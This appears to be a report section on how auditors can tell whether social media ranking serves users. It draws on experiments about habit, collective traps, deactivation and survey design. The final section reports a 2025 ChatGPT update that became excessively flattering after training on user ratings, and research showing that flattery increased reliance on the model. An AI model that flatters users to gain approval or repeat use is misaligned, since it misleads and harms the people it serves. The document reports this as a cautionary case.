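### Habit and self-control

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how people can use a service more while getting less from it. The model gives each user two selves. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and the model counts that self's interests as the user's welfare. The impulsive self reacts to one post at a time.

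Each post is worth v on average to the considered self, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else. After each post, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, the user would be better off leaving. But each post has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next post before the considered self can intervene. On average:

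posts per session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare per session = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted to see and the second covers the extra ones. If a visit would leave the user worse off on average, the considered self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the company gradually shifts to posts that are harder to resist:

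| Chance that a post appeals to impulse (p) | Posts per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

A company that tracked session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than without the service.

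Session length alone isn't enough to tell whether users are better off. If the company had instead found posts that held the considered self's interest for longer, raising q to about 0.923 with p at zero, sessions would also average 13 posts, but welfare would be 6.5 instead of 2.

Retention is a slightly better indicator of welfare. In this model, a returning user must be getting some benefit, because the considered self decides whether to visit. But the user returns at every stage until the last, even as welfare falls by 80%. Real users differ in what else they could be doing, so they would stop returning at different times and retention would fall gradually, though it would still be a late warning.

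In the model, irresistible posts aren't always bad. If posts that appeal to impulse are also ones that users value more on reflection, welfare can rise at first and fall only later. The model doesn't depend on greed either, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only by treating what they do as what they want.

The model assumes that people never open an app on impulse and that they correctly predict how a visit will go. If either assumption is wrong, even regular visits don't prove that someone benefits. The model also leaves out habit, where using a service today makes a person want it more tomorrow.

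In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the study behind the 2026 brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both habit and self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their Android phones to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Some of the apparent demand for these services was therefore habit.

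To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app. Most participants couldn't immediately override their limits. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which people who always did what they thought best would have no reason to pay for.

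Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the directly measured effect of the limits, because the model adds the long-run effect of habit. In the 2026 brief, they attribute less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

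The participants were volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, and surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment also didn't separate ranking from other reasons to pick up a phone, such as notifications and friends' messages. It is strong evidence that much use is unwanted, but it doesn't show how much of that use ranking causes.

Overuse also doesn't show that people would be better off without social media, since they can overuse it and still benefit from having it. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost US users about $20.3 billion a year in total, less than half the lowest estimate of what a single platform is worth to them.

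### When everyone would rather nobody used it

People may also stay because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call a product a trap if people choose to use it but would prefer that it didn't exist. In 2023 they tested whether TikTok and Instagram are traps in a study of more than 1,000 US college students.

The researchers asked the students to put a price on three situations, each lasting four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might carry out some of their choices, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In the table, a positive figure is the average payment users wanted to give up the platform, and a negative figure is what they would have paid to be rid of it.

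| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | $55 | $47 |
| The user leaves, and other participating students have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave, including the user | −$24 | −$6 |

By the usual measure, shown in the first row, 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users benefited from the platform. When the choice applied to everyone, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred to be without it.

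The difference between the first and last rows shows the cost of being left out. The average Instagram user's answers imply that, compared with nobody around them using the platform, they are $6 worse off using it but would be $53 worse off without it while others carried on. They therefore keep using it, and the company counts them as retained.

In a later brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the main reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone. Among these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave this reason.

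Students might have given negative answers because they dislike technology companies or because the questions pushed them that way. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked users of map apps the same questions. The average value stayed clearly positive even when everyone would lose access, so the method doesn't automatically produce negative figures.

The size of the effect is less certain. The collective deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so doubt may have led the estimates to understate the effect. But when the researchers asked TikTok users directly whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% said yes, compared with the 60% implied by their prices. For Instagram, the direct question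 gave 57%, which was higher than the prices implied. College students may also fear missing out more than older adults do. Some of the researchers founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have an interest in the finding.

Traps matter for drift because a company can raise retention by making people worse off when they stay away. If a ranking system started to rank posts higher when everyone at a university would be discussing them the next day, students would check the app more often and feel worse when they didn't, so retention could rise while welfare fell.

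An ordinary holdout would miss much of this harm, because its members live among people who use the new version and may feel left out too. To measure the harm, a company would have to assign whole communities to each version, as it would to measure effects on creators.

### Switching costs and the lack of alternatives

A dissatisfied user may also stay because people who leave usually can't take their followers, old posts and private groups with them. Suppose someone gets 10 units of value from a service and would get 9 from a rival, but would lose 4 by moving. They would stay until the value of the first service fell below 5, so drift could halve what they get from the service without changing its retention figure.

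The student experiment gives a rough estimate of how much an account's value depends on other users. Students valued a TikTok account 29% less, and an Instagram account 21% less, when the researchers told them that they would ask the other participants to leave too. The true share may be larger, since students would still have had friends on the platform who weren't in the experiment. A new rival can't offer this part of the value until enough people have moved to it.

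Companies can make it harder for users to switch platforms. Bursztyn and colleagues note that Meta limited how well its services worked with Vine, a former video app, and that X did the same with Instagram and LinkedIn. A US Senate bill, the ACCESS Act, would require communication services to work together, but earlier versions failed to pass. The researchers also warn that more platforms wouldn't necessarily free people from collective traps.

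However, people seem to find substitutes easily when they want to pass the time. When researchers paid people to leave Instagram for several weeks, all of the freed time went to other phone apps. Switching costs therefore probably better explain why people stay on a service they use to keep in touch than why they stay on one they use to watch strangers' videos. An auditor could ask users whether they know of a better service and what stops them from moving. If many say they would leave if their friends did, high retention is weak evidence that users are better off.

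### What happens when people stop

The most direct way to test whether a platform benefits people is to pay a random group to stop using it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe the largest such experiments in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. Working with Meta before the 2020 US election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

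A randomly chosen 27% of each group could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about leaving, and the comparison measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

The table gives the results alongside those of two smaller studies. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means people felt better. The studies used different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little.

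| Change in use | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook (study published in 2020) | 0.09 |
| Payments to use six types of app less, 2020 | 0.09 |
| Optional time limits on the same apps, 2020 | 0.04, not significant |
| Five extra weeks without Facebook, 2020 | 0.06 |
| Five extra weeks without Instagram, 2020 | 0.04, not significant after correction for multiple tests |

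These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each Facebook group, the one who had stayed away longer would report feeling better about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By comparison, psychological interventions such as therapy have an average effect of about 0.27 standard deviations. The effects could be larger for some people than the averages suggest. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers hadn't planned those comparisons in advance.

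The results are evidence against the view that people return only because a service makes them happier. They don't prove that the platforms harm people overall, since people may value news or contact with friends that doesn't affect their mood. The experiments also excluded the people who valued the platforms most, those who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. The election may also have changed the results, although the effects were no larger for people who were more politically engaged.

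The main problem for an auditor of ranking is that deactivation removes everything at once, including messages from friends, advertisements and the habit of checking, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking. A platform could make people unhappy however it ranked their posts, or improve their lives overall even as its ranking got steadily worse.

Repeating a deactivation experiment every year wouldn't solve this problem. When people leave Facebook, they spend most of the freed time on other apps, so the experiment mainly compares Facebook with those apps. If a rival video app became more distressing, leaving Facebook would look less beneficial even if Facebook's feed hadn't changed.

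Experiments that change only the ranking are more relevant. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to study a major ranking change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction". It found no difference in general well-being between people who got the change and a holdout group who went without it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect differences of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably very small. The survey could not rule out serious harm to a small group, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

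### Measures an auditor can repeat

An auditor who wants to track welfare over time has to ask people about it, and narrow questions usually work better than broad ones.

In item surveys, the company chooses posts and users at random, so a few very active people can't dominate the results as they do with likes. But small differences in wording matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that asking users whether a post angers them can produce quite different results from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, which leaves little room to record an improvement. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

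A company that can choose the wording of survey questions can pick wording that favors the answer it wants, so auditors should fix the questions before the first wave. If a question has to change, they can give half the sample the old version and half the new one for one wave, to measure how much the wording alone shifts the answers.

The timing of a survey also matters. In the two-selves model's example of a session with 13 posts, the first ten are worth 1.5 each on average and the last three are worth nothing. A survey at the start of a session would give 1.5, the same as before the company made posts harder to resist. A survey at random points would average about 1.15 and so detect the decline, but it would still leave out the value of what the user could have done with that time instead.

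Questions about regret and loss of control measure this more directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends outside surveys of regret as a check on platforms. Allcott and colleagues used two questions that would be easy to reuse: how often people used their phone for longer than they intended, and by how much they would ideally have changed their use over the past three weeks. About 40% would have cut it by more than a fifth, while about 42% wanted no change. In the experiment, both the payments and the time limits clearly reduced the loss of control people reported, but only the payments measurably improved well-being. Such questions may therefore detect changes that a general question about happiness would miss.

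The weakness of surveys about regret is that people's answers can change even when the feed hasn't. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in a case about social media addiction. After weeks of news about such a case, more people might describe their own use as a problem. To account for this, the auditor can ask the same questions about television or video games and check whether regret about social media has risen more.

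Surveys about recent experience cover more than a single post but less than general well-being. Meta has run one asking people whether they encountered things such as bullying or misinformation in the past seven days. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had reduced the severity of the bullying people reported, but not how common it was, compared with a holdout group. Overall satisfaction is much harder to shift. One internal Facebook document described measures of it as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

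Low response rates make this worse. To reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations against a much larger comparison group, a company needs about 19,600 answers from its holdout. If 2% of people respond, it has to survey nearly a million. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample won't correct that.

An auditor can use an independent panel to avoid relying on the company. For its Neely Social Media Index, the University of Southern California's Neely Center repeatedly surveys a representative panel of US adults. Respondents report whether, in the past 28 days, they had a bad experience on each service they use, saw content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful or felt a meaningful connection with others. Because the questions are the same for every service, an auditor can check whether one platform is getting worse while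 others are not.

Panels like this are too small to detect subtle drift. If 1,000 panel members use a service and 20% report a bad experience, the smallest change that two separate samples of that size could reliably detect is about five percentage points. Interviewing the same people twice might reduce that to 3.5 points, if their answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.5. For a service with only 100 users on the panel, the smallest detectable change with separate samples would be about 16 points. Researchers also have to keep interviewing panel members who stop using a service, or survivor bias will distort the trend.

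A survey's results can depend on how it weights light and heavy users. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, while the heaviest users favour algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Perhaps ranking serves heavy users better, or perhaps people who dislike it use social media less. An auditor should therefore report results for light and heavy users separately. Preferences can also depend on the content, as the Twitter audit found for political posts.

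### Reading retention and welfare together

A recent ChatGPT update did well in user tests but served users badly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks weakened the safeguards against flattery. In later experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed personal conflicts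 with a flattering model became less willing to repair them but more willing to use that model again. The experiments measured people's intentions rather than their use over months, so they don't show how flattery affects retention.

An auditor should measure retention and welfare separately for everyone in the original cohort, including those who leave. To attribute a change to the ranking system, the auditor also needs a holdout group that stays on the old ranking.

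| Retention | Welfare | What an auditor should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The service is probably serving its users better. Check that no group is losing out, and that people aren't staying mainly for fear of missing out. |
| Rising | Falling | Retention is misleading, and the company should stop using it alone to approve changes. Look for growing regret, loss of control or pressure to keep up with others. |
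| Falling | Rising | The lost use may have been unwanted, for example if the company has stopped sending needless notifications. Ask the people who left whether they are better off before treating the fall as a failure. |
| Falling | Falling | The service is probably getting worse for its users, and some have had enough. Find out which groups left first, and test whether restoring the old mix of content improves both measures. |
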